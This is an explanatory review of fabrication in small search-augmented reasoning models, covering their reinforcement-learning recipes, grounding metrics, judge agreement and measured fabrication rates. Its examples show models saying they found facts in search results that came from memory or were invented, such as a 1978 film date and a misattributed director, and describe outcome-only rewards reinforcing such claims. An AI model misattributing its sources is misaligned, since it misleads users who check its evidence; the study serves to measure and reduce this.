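# Fabrication in Small Search-Augmented Reasoning Models: How Often It Happens and Which Training Choices Matter

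## How small search-augmented reasoning models work and are trained

A search-augmented reasoning model, or search model, is a language model trained to alternate between writing out its reasoning and querying a search engine before it answers. The search engine usually covers a fixed copy of Wikipedia rather than the live web. Several groups published methods for training search models by reinforcement learning in early 2025. Much of the work since then uses small models, which have up to about 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). A research group can train a model of this size on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

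Search is meant to tie a model's answers to text that someone can check. Small search models sometimes state as fact something that the retrieved passages do not support. This failure is called fabrication, and the models' records show where it begins.

### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of a 7-billion-parameter model answering a question about the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires linking two or more facts. Here the model must identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace.

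The model first wrote that it needed the birthplace of the singer who created Curious, and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The search engine returned a Wikipedia passage that mentions Britney Spears. The model used that name in its next reasoning step and searched for "Britney Spears birthplace", which returned a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search, on McComb, which Jin and colleagues interpret as the model checking its conclusion. Its final answer was "McComb, Mississippi".

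The full record of such an attempt is called a trajectory. It contains reasoning, search queries, retrieved information and the final answer, each between its own pair of tags. In the perfume trajectory, every link in the chain is grounded, meaning that text retrieved in the same trajectory supports it. Jin and colleagues also trained the same starting model without a search engine. That version had only its parametric knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its weights. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé, born in Houston, and answered "Houston".

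A search model still has that parametric knowledge and can fall back on it when a search doesn't return the passage it needs. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models were asked which of two films came out first, *Ek Ladka Ek Ladki* or *The Original Latin Kings of Comedy*. A model trained by the Search-R1 method put both titles into one query. The retrieved passages dated the first film to June 1992 and contained nothing about the second. Instead of searching again for the missing date, the model wrote that it had found both dates, put the second film in 1978, and named it as the earlier one. A model trained by Huang and colleagues' own method did search again, and retrieved a passage that gave 2002. When prompted to recall facts without searching, this second model also produced 1978, which suggests that the wrong date came from the weights rather than from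 a misread passage.

The tags separate the model's text from the search results. But within a block of reasoning, nothing marks whether a sentence is based on a retrieved passage or on the model's memory, and the model can use the phrase "I found" for either.

A model can also introduce information from memory in its search queries. In another record from Jin and colleagues, the model had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. Three searches failed to identify the film. The fourth query named Sam Peckinpah, who does not appear in any of the printed passages, although these are excerpts and an unprinted part may have mentioned him. The search engine returned a passage about Peckinpah, and the model gave him as the answer, but the reference answer is Louis King.

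### The usual training recipe

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats Search-R1 as the standard example of a search model, and researchers across the field use Search-R1's recipe with small changes.

Training starts from an existing open model, most often Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters (3B or 7B). Developers use either the "base" version, which is trained only to continue text, or the "instruct" version, which is also trained to follow instructions. In the Search-R1 recipe, developers do not show the model worked examples of good searching. They give it a short prompt with instructions to reason each time it receives new information. The prompt also allows the model to search any number of times and to answer as soon as it needs no further outside knowledge, so the model determines when its memory is sufficient. The prompt does not mention the option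 of answering "I don't know".

The text collection is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia cut into passages. A retriever, a smaller model called E5, compares each query with the passages and returns the closest matches. Search-R1 uses three passages per query, and the similar recipe in *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses five. When Jin and colleagues trained a 7B model with one, three and five passages per query, its average accuracy over seven test sets was 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0%, respectively. They suspect that one passage too often lacks the needed fact, and that five bring in so much irrelevant text that training may discourage the model from using what it retrieves.

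Whenever the model closes a search tag during an attempt, a program pauses generation, runs the query, pastes the retrieved passages into the text and lets the model continue. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its action limit, which Jin and colleagues set at four.

The training questions come with a reference answer and nothing else. Jin and colleagues pooled two sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, for a total of about 170,000 questions by Huang and colleagues' count; Chen and colleagues used the 19,938 training questions of MuSiQue alone. Once an attempt is over, a simple formula compares its final answer with the reference. Search-R1 uses exact match, which is 1 if the two agree word for word (after a program has evened out trivial differences such as capital letters) and 0 otherwise. Other recipes use token-F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

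$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

An answer of "McComb" to the perfume question would score 0 on exact match and 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, on token-F1.

An outcome reward is computed from the final answer alone, and neither formula contains a term for the retrieved passages. Huang and colleagues describe a Search-R1 model that was asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. None of the three retrieved documents named the place. The model correctly answered Paris but wrote that it knew this from the search results. Exact match would give that attempt the same full mark as one that had found the city in a document.

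The last step adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. A trajectory contains both the model's own words and passages from the search engine, and training on both would teach the model to produce passages it didn't write. Developers therefore leave the retrieved tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, but the model still reads them. With this masking, Jin and colleagues' 7B base model averaged 43.1% exact match, compared with 34.3% without it, and their 3B base model averaged 30.3%, compared with 26.2%.

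### From reward to weight change: GRPO and PPO

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both turn the reward into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse an attempt went than expected, but they estimate the expected reward differently.

GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and takes the group's own average as the expectation. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

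$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

An attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of five attempts matches the reference exactly and four do not, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all five fail, every reward equals the average and no attempt stands out. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) stress this property in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, because a group whose attempts all score the same adds almost nothing to the update, however many were wrong.

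The same advantage applies to the whole attempt, so when the final answer is right, training reinforces a sentence that invents a date as well as one that reports a passage accurately.

PPO gets its expectation from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. With Jin and colleagues' settings, the advantage at each token is in effect the final reward minus the critic's prediction there. Credit can therefore vary along a trajectory, but only when the critic's prediction does, and the reward still depends only on the final answer. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained, so GRPO saves roughly half the memory and computation by not using one. Both algorithms also limit the size of each update and penalise drift from the starting model.

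In Jin and colleagues' comparison, GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed late in training, while PPO stayed stable. They call the final performance comparable, and in three of their four pairs of models GRPO finished only about one point ahead. But in the fourth pair, which used the 7B base model, PPO reached 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%.

### Six models that recur in the evidence

Search-R1 is trained with a reward based only on whether its final answer exactly matches the reference. Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch at 7B and 32B with a reward equal to the answer's token-F1, or 0.1 if the answer shares no word with the reference but the tags are correct. A reward for correct tags is called a format reward.

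*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model gets half a point for searching at least once and half a point for correct format, regardless of its answer. In the second, the reward is the answer's token-F1 score, minus two points for a format error. One format rule forbids the model from writing "retrieved" documents itself without calling the search engine. R1-Searcher also departs from the usual recipe by using the Reinforce++ algorithm, a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen2.5-7B.

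AutoRefine adds a step in which the model distils the useful content of the retrieved passages before reasoning further. Training rewards the model for its answer and, separately, for the quality of what it retrieves and distils (*Search and Refine During Think*, 2025).

IKEA is designed to reduce the number of searches. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), a correct answer earns a bonus that shrinks with every retrieval, a wrong answer without a search earns nothing, and a wrong answer after searching earns a separate fixed amount. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) reports that the training questions are a balanced mix of ones the model can answer from memory and ones that require a search.

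*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes DeSA, which rewards good searching in the first stage of training and good answers in the second. Xu and colleagues still group it with the models trained on outcome rewards.

### The test questions, and how often the answers are wrong

Most of the evaluation uses four sets of multi-hop questions. HotpotQA consists of two-hop questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. 2WikiMultiHopQA draws on Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, and its questions need two to four facts. MuSiQue questions, built by chaining single-fact questions together, also need two to four facts and are usually the hardest of the four sets. Bamboogle has 125 handwritten two-hop questions, chosen because a popular search engine could not answer them directly. The first three sets came with supporting paragraphs, which Chen and colleagues discard so that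 the model has to find its own evidence.

Alongside these, papers usually report results on three single-hop datasets: Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries; TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions; and PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure entities.

The table shows the exact-match scores, in per cent, that Jin and colleagues report for Search-R1 trained with PPO, and the test set sizes that Huang and colleagues list.

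| Test set | Facts to link | Questions | 3B base | 3B instruct | 7B base | 7B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | 3,610 | 40.6 | 34.1 | 48.0 | 39.3 |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 11,313 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| PopQA | 1 | 14,267 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 45.7 | 39.7 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 7,405 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2–4 | 12,576 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 41.4 |
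| MuSiQue | 2–4 | 2,417 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Bamboogle | 2 | 125 | 8.8 | 26.4 | 43.2 | 36.8 |
| Average | | | 30.3 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 38.5 |

By exact match, the best 7B model gets more than half of HotpotQA and four fifths of MuSiQue wrong, and the 3B base model gets 95% of MuSiQue wrong. But exact match overstates the failures. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, Search-R1 retrieved a passage saying that the self-titled record is often called "The Blue Album", repeated this in its reasoning, and answered "Weezer". It scored zero because the reference was "The Blue Album". Chen and colleagues also had a language model judge whether ReSearch's answers matched the reference in meaning. This raised their 7B base model's score from 40.6% to 60.3% on HotpotQA and from 21.7% to 32.2% on MuSiQue, which still leaves about two fifths of the first set and two thirds of the second wrong.

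The 3B figures also depend on the training run. Huang and colleagues retrained the 3B base model with GRPO and a later version of the Search-R1 recipe, and it averaged 37.2%, with 16.0% on MuSiQue. Their 7B version averaged 41.5%, so the gap between the two sizes was about 4 points instead of about 13.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the search helped produce it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the untrained 3B model scored 24.4% without a search engine, only three points below the trained 3B base model with one. Comparison questions like the one about the two films help explain how a model can answer correctly without search, since picking a title at random is right half the time.

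Most of the evidence about these models comes from backbones (the starting models) released in 2024, mainly Qwen2.5 and to a lesser extent Llama 3.1. Jayadas and colleagues observe that nearly all published results are for 3B to 32B models from earlier generations, and Huang and colleagues were still using Qwen2.5 in 2026. Newer backbones are starting to appear. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) keeps the Search-R1 search setup, with about 21 million Wikipedia entries and three results per query, but trains Qwen3-4B as well as Qwen2.5-7B. Jayadas and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, and their best run raised its average exact match on the same seven sets from 9.2% to 35.2%, above either 3B model in the table. The comparison somewhat favors their model, because they retrieved five passages per query and picked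 the best checkpoint using the test questions. The result is still a reason to be careful about treating a limit measured on a 3B model from 2024 as a limit of small models in general.

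## What counts as fabrication and how it is measured

Comparing a model's answer with the reference answer shows whether it is right. Checking whether it is grounded takes more work, because a person or another language model has to compare what the model wrote with the passages it retrieved. Both right and wrong answers are sometimes grounded and sometimes not.

### Right or wrong, grounded or not

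McComb, the answer to the perfume question, was right and grounded. Paris, the answer to the Louisiana Purchase question, was right but ungrounded.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a trajectory whose answer was wrong and ungrounded. A 14-billion-parameter search model was asked for the birthplace of the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas*. Its first search returned passages about other films and about Ralph Pappier, an Argentine director. The model noted that the passages did not mention the film and searched again, with similar results. It then wrote that the search result showed that Pappier directed the film, looked up his birthplace, and answered "Shanghai, China". The reference answer is "Italian".

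An answer can also be grounded but wrong, usually because the retrieved passage is wrong or outdated. A model that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the current British prime minister would find Theresa May, who left office in 2019. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a search model can inherit errors and gaps from its text collection. Strict scoring also marks some grounded answers wrong, such as the Weezer answer, which matched the retrieved passage but not the wording of the reference.

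### When a true statement counts as fabrication

A statement is fabricated if the retrieved text does not support it, whether or not it is true, so the Paris and Shanghai answers are both fabrications.

Researchers do not always use the word this way, even within one paper. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues describe evidence fabrication as bypassing the retrieved information and producing an incorrect answer. In the body, they define it by grounding alone and instruct their judge to ignore whether the answer is correct. They also report a fabrication rate for correct answers, which would be zero by definition if fabrication required a wrong answer.

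Whether a measure flags the Paris answer as fabricated depends on what researchers compare the answer with. It fails a comparison with the retrieved passages, because none of them names Paris, but passes a comparison with the reference answer. Some researchers compare the final answer with the model's own last reasoning step. The Paris answer passes that check too, because the model had written in that step that the signing took place in Paris.

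There is a good case for counting such answers as fabrication. The model attributed the location to the search results, so a reader checking this would look for a passage that doesn't exist. Filling a gap from memory also produced the false 1978 release date in the film comparison, and the two cases differ only in whether the model's memory was accurate.

One objection to a pure grounding measure is that memory can be a legitimate source. A model that reliably recalls where a treaty was signed is more useful than one that guesses, but the measure treats them alike. Huang and colleagues' own method allows for this by having the model state, just before it answers, whether it relied on internal knowledge or external information. The boundary between background knowledge and fabrication is also unclear. A passage that says someone was born in Manhattan supports "born in the United States" only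 for a reader who knows where Manhattan is. The published judge prompts do not specify how much background knowledge a model may add.

### A verdict on the whole trajectory

The most direct measure is the fabrication rate:

$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{trajectories judged ungrounded}}{\text{trajectories judged}}$$

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, as the judge. They asked it whether "the reasoning steps or the final answer" depended on facts stated in the block of retrieved information. The judge wrote a short reason, then labeled the trajectory as grounded or not. They ran this on their full evaluation set of 51,713 questions from seven test sets and averaged four runs.

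They don't say whether they pooled all the questions or averaged the results from the seven sets. Pooling would give PopQA, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA about 74% of the weight and MuSiQue less than 5%, and more than half of the questions would be single-hop. Averaging the sets would give Bamboogle, the smallest, as much weight as PopQA, the largest.

The prompt's wording is also open to interpretation. In the film comparison, the model took 1992 from a passage and 1978 from memory. A lenient judge could label the trajectory as grounded because its reasoning did depend on a retrieved fact, while a strict judge would require support for both dates. Huang and colleagues clearly regard this trajectory as fabrication, but their prompt doesn't specify that every step needs support. It also doesn't cover abstentions, where the model answers "I don't know", or attempts where the model never searched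 and so had no retrieved information to depend on.

A more serious problem affects comparisons between Huang and colleagues' model and others. In a Search-R1 trajectory, the information block contains only retrieved passages. In their method, a program also prompts the model to recall facts about each query and puts them in the same block under the label "internal". The false 1978 date in the film comparison appeared there. If the judge received the block in that form, a statement from memory could count as grounded for their model but as fabrication for Search-R1. The paper does not mention removing the recalled facts before judging, so part of any difference between the two rates could come from the format of the trajectories.

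### Verdicts on the links between steps

Xu and colleagues, whose training method is called VERITAS, score the model at three points where it moves from one kind of text to the next. Each score is the share of judged pairs that pass. Separate scores help show where a trajectory went wrong, which a single verdict does not.

| Score | Pair that the judge or program compares | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
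| Think-search faithfulness | A reasoning step and the query after it | The query follows from the reasoning |
| Information-think faithfulness | Retrieved passages and the reasoning step after them | The reasoning is based on the passages |
| Think-answer faithfulness | The last reasoning step and the final answer | The reasoning supports the answer |

Information-think faithfulness is the closest of these to a test for fabrication. Xu and colleagues define a faithful step as a valid synthesis, summary or logical deduction from the newly retrieved text. They write that their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, should flag reasoning that ignores the evidence, contradicts it or adds unsupported claims. But the prompt they print uses a much looser criterion, under which the judge outputs 1 if the reasoning "considers the retrieved information" and 0 otherwise.

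A step can consider a passage and still add an invented fact. In the *Winds of the Pampas* trajectory, the model discussed the passages about Pappier and then credited him with a film that those passages don't mention. That step would pass under a literal reading of the prompt.

The score also penalises steps that contain no fabrication, so an information-think score of 60% does not mean that 40% of the steps contain fabrication. Xu and colleagues found that one low-scoring version of Search-R1 often went straight from a search to its next query without commenting on what it had retrieved. This is poor use of evidence, but it is not fabrication because the model made no claim. Another of their examples involves a question about Louisa Goldman's husband. A retrieved passage named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker, but the model overlooked this and wrote that there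 was no information about her husband.

Think-answer faithfulness concerns a different failure, in which the answer departs from the model's own reasoning. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned confusedly about parapsychology and something it called "Real Time Part", and then answered "reality television". They measure faithfulness with a substring match, which checks whether the answer appears word for word in the last reasoning step, and with an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text logically follows from another. Neither method checks the retrieved passages, so an answer based on an invented fact passes as long as the model stated that fact in its reasoning, as "Shanghai, China" does under the substring match.

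Xu and colleagues score think-search faithfulness with both the entailment model and the Claude judge. This score measures whether the model searches for the information its reasoning has just identified as needed, which has little to do with fabrication.

### Errors in steps without a search

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measure how often a model goes wrong when it reasons without searching. They call this the under-search rate:

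$$\text{under-search rate} = \frac{\text{steps without a search whose answer is wrong}}{\text{steps without a search}}$$

The calculation starts with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which splits each trajectory into steps and identifies those that contain only reasoning. For each of those steps, ChatGPT-4o writes a reference answer to the question or sub-question that the search model was working on. QwQ-32B then decides whether the search model's answer matches this reference.

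This is a measure of correctness, so a true statement from memory passes, and a false one counts as an error even if the model took it from an earlier passage. The name implies that a search would have prevented the error, but the procedure doesn't test this. The model may have already found the right passage and misread it. The reference answers can also be wrong, or conflict with the 2018 Wikipedia text where facts have changed. The denominator includes only steps without a search, so a model that searches at nearly every step can have a high rate after only a few errors.

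Wu and colleagues pair this with an over-search rate, the share of search steps that the model did not need. They cut the trajectory off just before a search and have the model answer from its own knowledge. If QwQ-32B classifies that answer as equivalent to the one the model gave after searching, the search counts as unnecessary. The procedure compares the two answers only with each other, so they could both be wrong, even though Wu and colleagues describe these as steps that the model could have answered correctly without searching.

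### Scores that include abstentions

A model that lacks evidence can abstain instead of fabricating. Liu and colleagues train models to do this, and they evaluate the results with a set of scores from earlier research on refusal. Of $N$ questions, let $N_c$ be the number of correct answers, $N_w$ the number of wrong answers and $N_r$ the number of abstentions. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{N_c}{N - N_r}, \qquad r = \frac{N_r}{N}$$

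Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, precision is the share of its answers that are correct, excluding "I don't know" responses, and $r$ is the "I don't know" rate. GPT-4 judges whether each answer matches the reference. Liu and colleagues also report exact match. One of their 7B models has an accuracy of 58.0% on HotpotQA when GPT-4 is the judge and 42.0% by exact match.

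They combine the three quantities into a reliability score:

$$\text{reliability} = (1 - r) \times \text{precision} + r \times \text{accuracy}$$

They present it as a balance. For a model that rarely abstains, most of the weight is on precision, and as abstentions increase, the weight moves to accuracy, which is meant to discourage lazy refusals. But the formula simplifies. Since $1 - r$ equals $(N - N_r)/N$, multiplying it by precision cancels the number of answered questions and leaves $N_c/N$, which is accuracy. Therefore

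$$\text{reliability} = \text{accuracy} + r \times \text{accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 + r)$$

The published figures confirm this. The same 7B model has an accuracy of 58.0% and a precision of 66.6% on HotpotQA, so its "I don't know" rate is 1 − 58.0/66.6, or 12.9%. Multiplying 58.0 by 1.129 gives 65.5, the reliability that Liu and colleagues report.

Reliability is thus accuracy plus a bonus for abstaining, and it does not measure grounding. The bonus depends on how accurate the model already is. For a model with 45% accuracy and a 10% "I don't know" rate, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the score by about 0.4 times as much as replacing it with a right answer. For a model with 15% accuracy that never abstains, the figure is 0.15. Weak models therefore gain the least from abstaining, even though they have the most wrong answers to avoid. A model that answers 10 of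 100 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the other 90 has a reliability of 19%, slightly lower than the 20% for a model with 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues also report a rejection success rate to check whether abstentions are sensible. It is the share of the questions their model abstained on that a second model, trained without any reward for abstaining, fails to answer. This rate needs to be compared with the second model's failure rate on all questions. If the second model fails on half of them, a model that abstained at random would also have a rejection success rate of about 50%.

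### A hundred questions through every measure

Suppose a search model receives 100 questions. It answers 45 correctly, but 5 of those answers are ungrounded. It answers 45 incorrectly, and 15 of those are ungrounded. It abstains on the other 10.

The scores for individual steps need a few more assumptions. Let every attempt contain two searches, each followed by a reasoning step, and let the second of these steps state the answer. Let each ungrounded attempt contain one unsupported step, and let the judges make no mistakes. The measures then give these results:

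| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| "I don't know" rate | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Precision | 45 / 90 | 50% |
| Reliability | 45% × 1.10 | 49.5% |
| Fabrication rate, all questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Fabrication rate, answered questions | 20 / 90 | 22.2% |
| Fabrication rate, right answers | 5 / 45 | 11.1% |
| Fabrication rate, wrong answers | 15 / 45 | 33.3% |
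| Information-think faithfulness | 180 / 200 steps | 90% |
| Think-answer faithfulness | 90 / 90 answers | 100% |
| Error rate of steps without a search | 45 / 90 steps | 50% |

In the last row, the final reasoning step of each answered attempt counts as that attempt's only step without a search. By this measure, 30 grounded attempts are errors because their answers were wrong, and 5 ungrounded attempts pass because their answers were right.

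If all 45 right answers were ungrounded instead of 5, the fabrication rate over all questions would rise from 20% to 60%. Accuracy, precision, reliability, think-answer faithfulness and the error rate of steps without a search would stay the same.

Information-think faithfulness can also fall with no change in fabrication. If the model moved on to its next query without comment after 60 of its searches, those steps would also fail and the score would drop from 90% to 60%.

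Calculating the fabrication rate over answered questions avoids two problems that abstentions cause. If the judge labelled the 10 abstentions as ungrounded, because "I don't know" doesn't depend on any retrieved fact, the rate over all questions would be 30%. If it labelled them as grounded, a model could lower that rate by abstaining more often, even if it fabricated just as often when it did answer.

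A second model that never abstains and gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones has a reliability of 50%, slightly above the first model's 49.5%, even though it has the same precision and gives five more wrong answers. Its reliability would be 50% no matter how many of its answers were fabricated.

### How far people have checked the judges

Most of these measures rely on a language model's verdict, so their value depends on how often a careful person would agree with it. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of steps are faithful, a judge that labels every step as faithful is right 95% of the time without having read anything. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which corrects for chance:

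$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues give the most detail. Running Claude on every training attempt would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a smaller reward model to reproduce its judgments. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 pairs of retrieved passages and reasoning steps from Search-R1 trajectories, then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 24,000 of them and kept 3,000 for testing. One author then labelled 100 of the test pairs by hand.

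| Labeller | Agreement with the author, 100 pairs | Kappa | Agreement with Claude 3.7 labels, 3,000 pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 0.70 | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 0.74 | 91.5% | 0.83 |
| Distilled reward model | 91% | 0.82 | 89.9% | 0.80 |

The 92.0% in the first row is how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict when it labelled the same pairs again, even with its sampling randomness set to zero. The distilled model comes close to that ceiling, whereas the same Qwen model without the extra training reached only 75.3%.

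The human check is encouraging, but it covers only 100 pairs. Each agreement figure has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so the distilled model's four-pair lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. A single annotator, who was also an author, labelled the pairs, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The paper doesn't say whether the annotator used the strict definition of faithfulness or the looser wording of the prompt.

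Agreement also varies with the model being evaluated. Across six search models and two test sets, the distilled model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on between 73% and 97% of pairs. The lowest figure came from the Search-R1 version that often skips over its search results. Claude passed 24% of that version's steps on Natural Questions, while the distilled model passed 34%. In the later experiments, Xu and colleagues used the distilled model both to reward their search models during training and to score them afterwards, so a search model could improve its score partly by learning what the distilled model accepts.

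The two versions of think-answer faithfulness agree much less. For the 7B Search-R1 model on HotpotQA, the substring match passed 77% of answers and the entailment model passed 46%. The two methods agreed on 68% of cases, with a kappa of 0.39. After reading some cases, Xu and colleagues concluded that the entailment model often rejects short answers that fit the reasoning. They adopted the substring match, though they acknowledge that it misses paraphrases.

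That explanation does not fit every model. For the 3B version of DeSA on Natural Questions, the entailment model was more lenient than the substring match, passing 73% of answers compared with 45%, and kappa was slightly below zero. The choice of method can even reverse a ranking. The 7B Search-R1 model scores higher than the 3B DeSA model on Natural Questions by substring match (81% to 45%) but lower by entailment (58% to 73%).

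Wu and colleagues report no human check of the steps extracted by QwQ-32B, the reference answers from ChatGPT-4o, or the matches between answers. An error in any of these would change the under-search rate.

Huang and colleagues checked their grounding judge by manually reviewing a random sample of 200 of its decisions under the same criteria, and confirmed 197 (98.5%). They do not report kappa, the number of reviewers, or whether the three errors were missed fabrications or false alarms. Their description suggests that the reviewers saw each verdict before deciding whether it was correct, which tends to raise agreement.

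A rough kappa can still be calculated from the fabrication rates in Huang and colleagues' paper, which range from about 4% to 16%. If the 200 decisions had a similar mix, a judge that labelled everything as grounded would have agreed with the reviewers 84% to 96% of the time, and 98.5% agreement would correspond to a kappa between about 0.8 and 0.94. That is good agreement, so judging errors alone are unlikely to explain large differences between models. Low rates are less certain. With three errors in 200, the judge's true error rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%, and the upper end is as large as the lowest fabrication rate in the paper.

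## What judges find in the reasoning of trained models

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge and found fabrication in about one in six attempts by a 3B Search-R1 model. Other groups have examined similar models with string matching and Claude, and some of their figures are much higher. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted.

### Three training methods at 3 billion parameters

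Huang and colleagues retrained Search-R1, IKEA and AutoRefine from the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B, using the original developers' published code. All three models searched the same copy of Wikipedia.

| Method | Fabrication rate | Average exact match, seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 37.2% |
| IKEA | 13.19% | 38.2% |
| AutoRefine | 11.1–11.5% | 38.6% |

AutoRefine's figure is a range because the paper's chart shows 11.1% while one of its tables implies 11.45%. The chart also puts IKEA slightly higher, at 13.4%.

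The three models are almost equally accurate, but Search-R1 fabricated in about five more attempts per hundred than AutoRefine. With 51,713 test questions, random variation among questions can't explain a gap that large. Judging errors could explain a smaller gap, such as the two-point difference between IKEA and AutoRefine. Huang and colleagues averaged four runs, but these seem to be repeated answers from the same trained models, so they don't show how much retraining would change the fabrication rate.

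IKEA's 13% rate is more uncertain because its training encourages the model to answer from memory when it can, and the judge's instructions don't cover attempts without a search. If the judge labelled such attempts as ungrounded, the 13% includes some answers that the model never presented as coming from a search.

### Fabrication in right and wrong answers

Huang and colleagues also report that, for Search-R1, the judge found fabrication in 7.57% of attempts with a right answer and 24.14% of attempts with a wrong one.

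Most of the fabricating attempts therefore ended in a wrong answer, but nearly a quarter ended in a right one, and a reward based on the answer alone would reinforce those. The judge considered three quarters of the wrong answers grounded, so most of this model's errors must have a cause other than fabrication, such as a misread passage or a passage about the wrong person.

A failed search leaves the model without the fact it needs, which makes both fabrication and a wrong answer more likely, so the split doesn't show that fabrication causes wrong answers.

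The paper reports fabrication rates for single-hop and multi-hop questions combined, with no breakdown by dataset. Its separate rates for correct and incorrect answers allow a rough estimate. Search-R1 answered 59% of TriviaQA and 16% of MuSiQue correctly by exact match. If the rates of 7.57% for correct answers and 24.14% for incorrect ones applied to every dataset, the overall fabrication rate would be about 14% on TriviaQA and 21% on MuSiQue. The real difference may be larger, because multi-hop questions like MuSiQue's give the model more gaps to fill.

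Huang and colleagues don't state how they decided which answers were right for this split, and their figures don't fit exact match. If $p$ is the share of right answers, the two rates must average out to the total:

$$7.57p + 24.14(1 - p) = 16.08$$

This gives $p$ = 0.486, so about 49% of answers counted as right. The same model averaged 37.2% by exact match, or 42.9% when each test set is weighted by its number of questions, which is still almost six points lower. Huang and colleagues' own model has a similar gap, with an implied 51% compared with 47% by weighted exact match.

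The gap runs in the same direction for both models, which suggests that Huang and colleagues used a more lenient rule. They may have used the substring match in Search-R1's evaluation script. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside exact match, but it added only about two points in that paper's Search-R1 run. Huang and colleagues may instead have used a language model to compare answers, or left out attempts that never produced an answer. The choice doesn't affect the total of 16.08%. Under exact match, some answers would move from the correct group to the incorrect one, which would probably lower the 24.14%.

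### Another estimate for right answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues also measured how often a 3B Search-R1 model gives a right answer without support, using a program instead of a judge. The program checks whether the reference answer, or an accepted alternative spelling, appears in any passage retrieved during the attempt. They retrained Search-R1 from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and tested it on the same seven sets as Huang and colleagues. The retrieved text contained the answer for 76.9% of the right answers and lacked it for 23.1%, about three times the 7.57% that the GPT judge considered ungrounded.

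String matching produces both false alarms and false negatives. It raises a false alarm when the answer is "yes" or "no", because a model has to infer such an answer and can't copy it from a passage. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran the program on the supporting documents for 90,447 HotpotQA training questions. It failed to find the answer for 3.6% of the questions, almost all of them yes/no questions. They expect more false alarms on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many comparison questions.

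The program can also pass an answer that the passages mention but don't support. In the film comparison, the retrieved text named *Ek Ladka Ek Ladki*, the correct answer, but had no date for the other film. A model that invented a later date for that film would have chosen correctly, and the program would have counted its answer as supported. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the program only for missed answers, so the number of false passes is unknown.

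Their 23.1% may also be somewhat too high because of how they combined the test sets. They multiplied the average share of attempts that retrieved the answer by the average accuracy of those attempts. Both tend to be lower on the harder sets, which makes the product of the two averages smaller than the true average.

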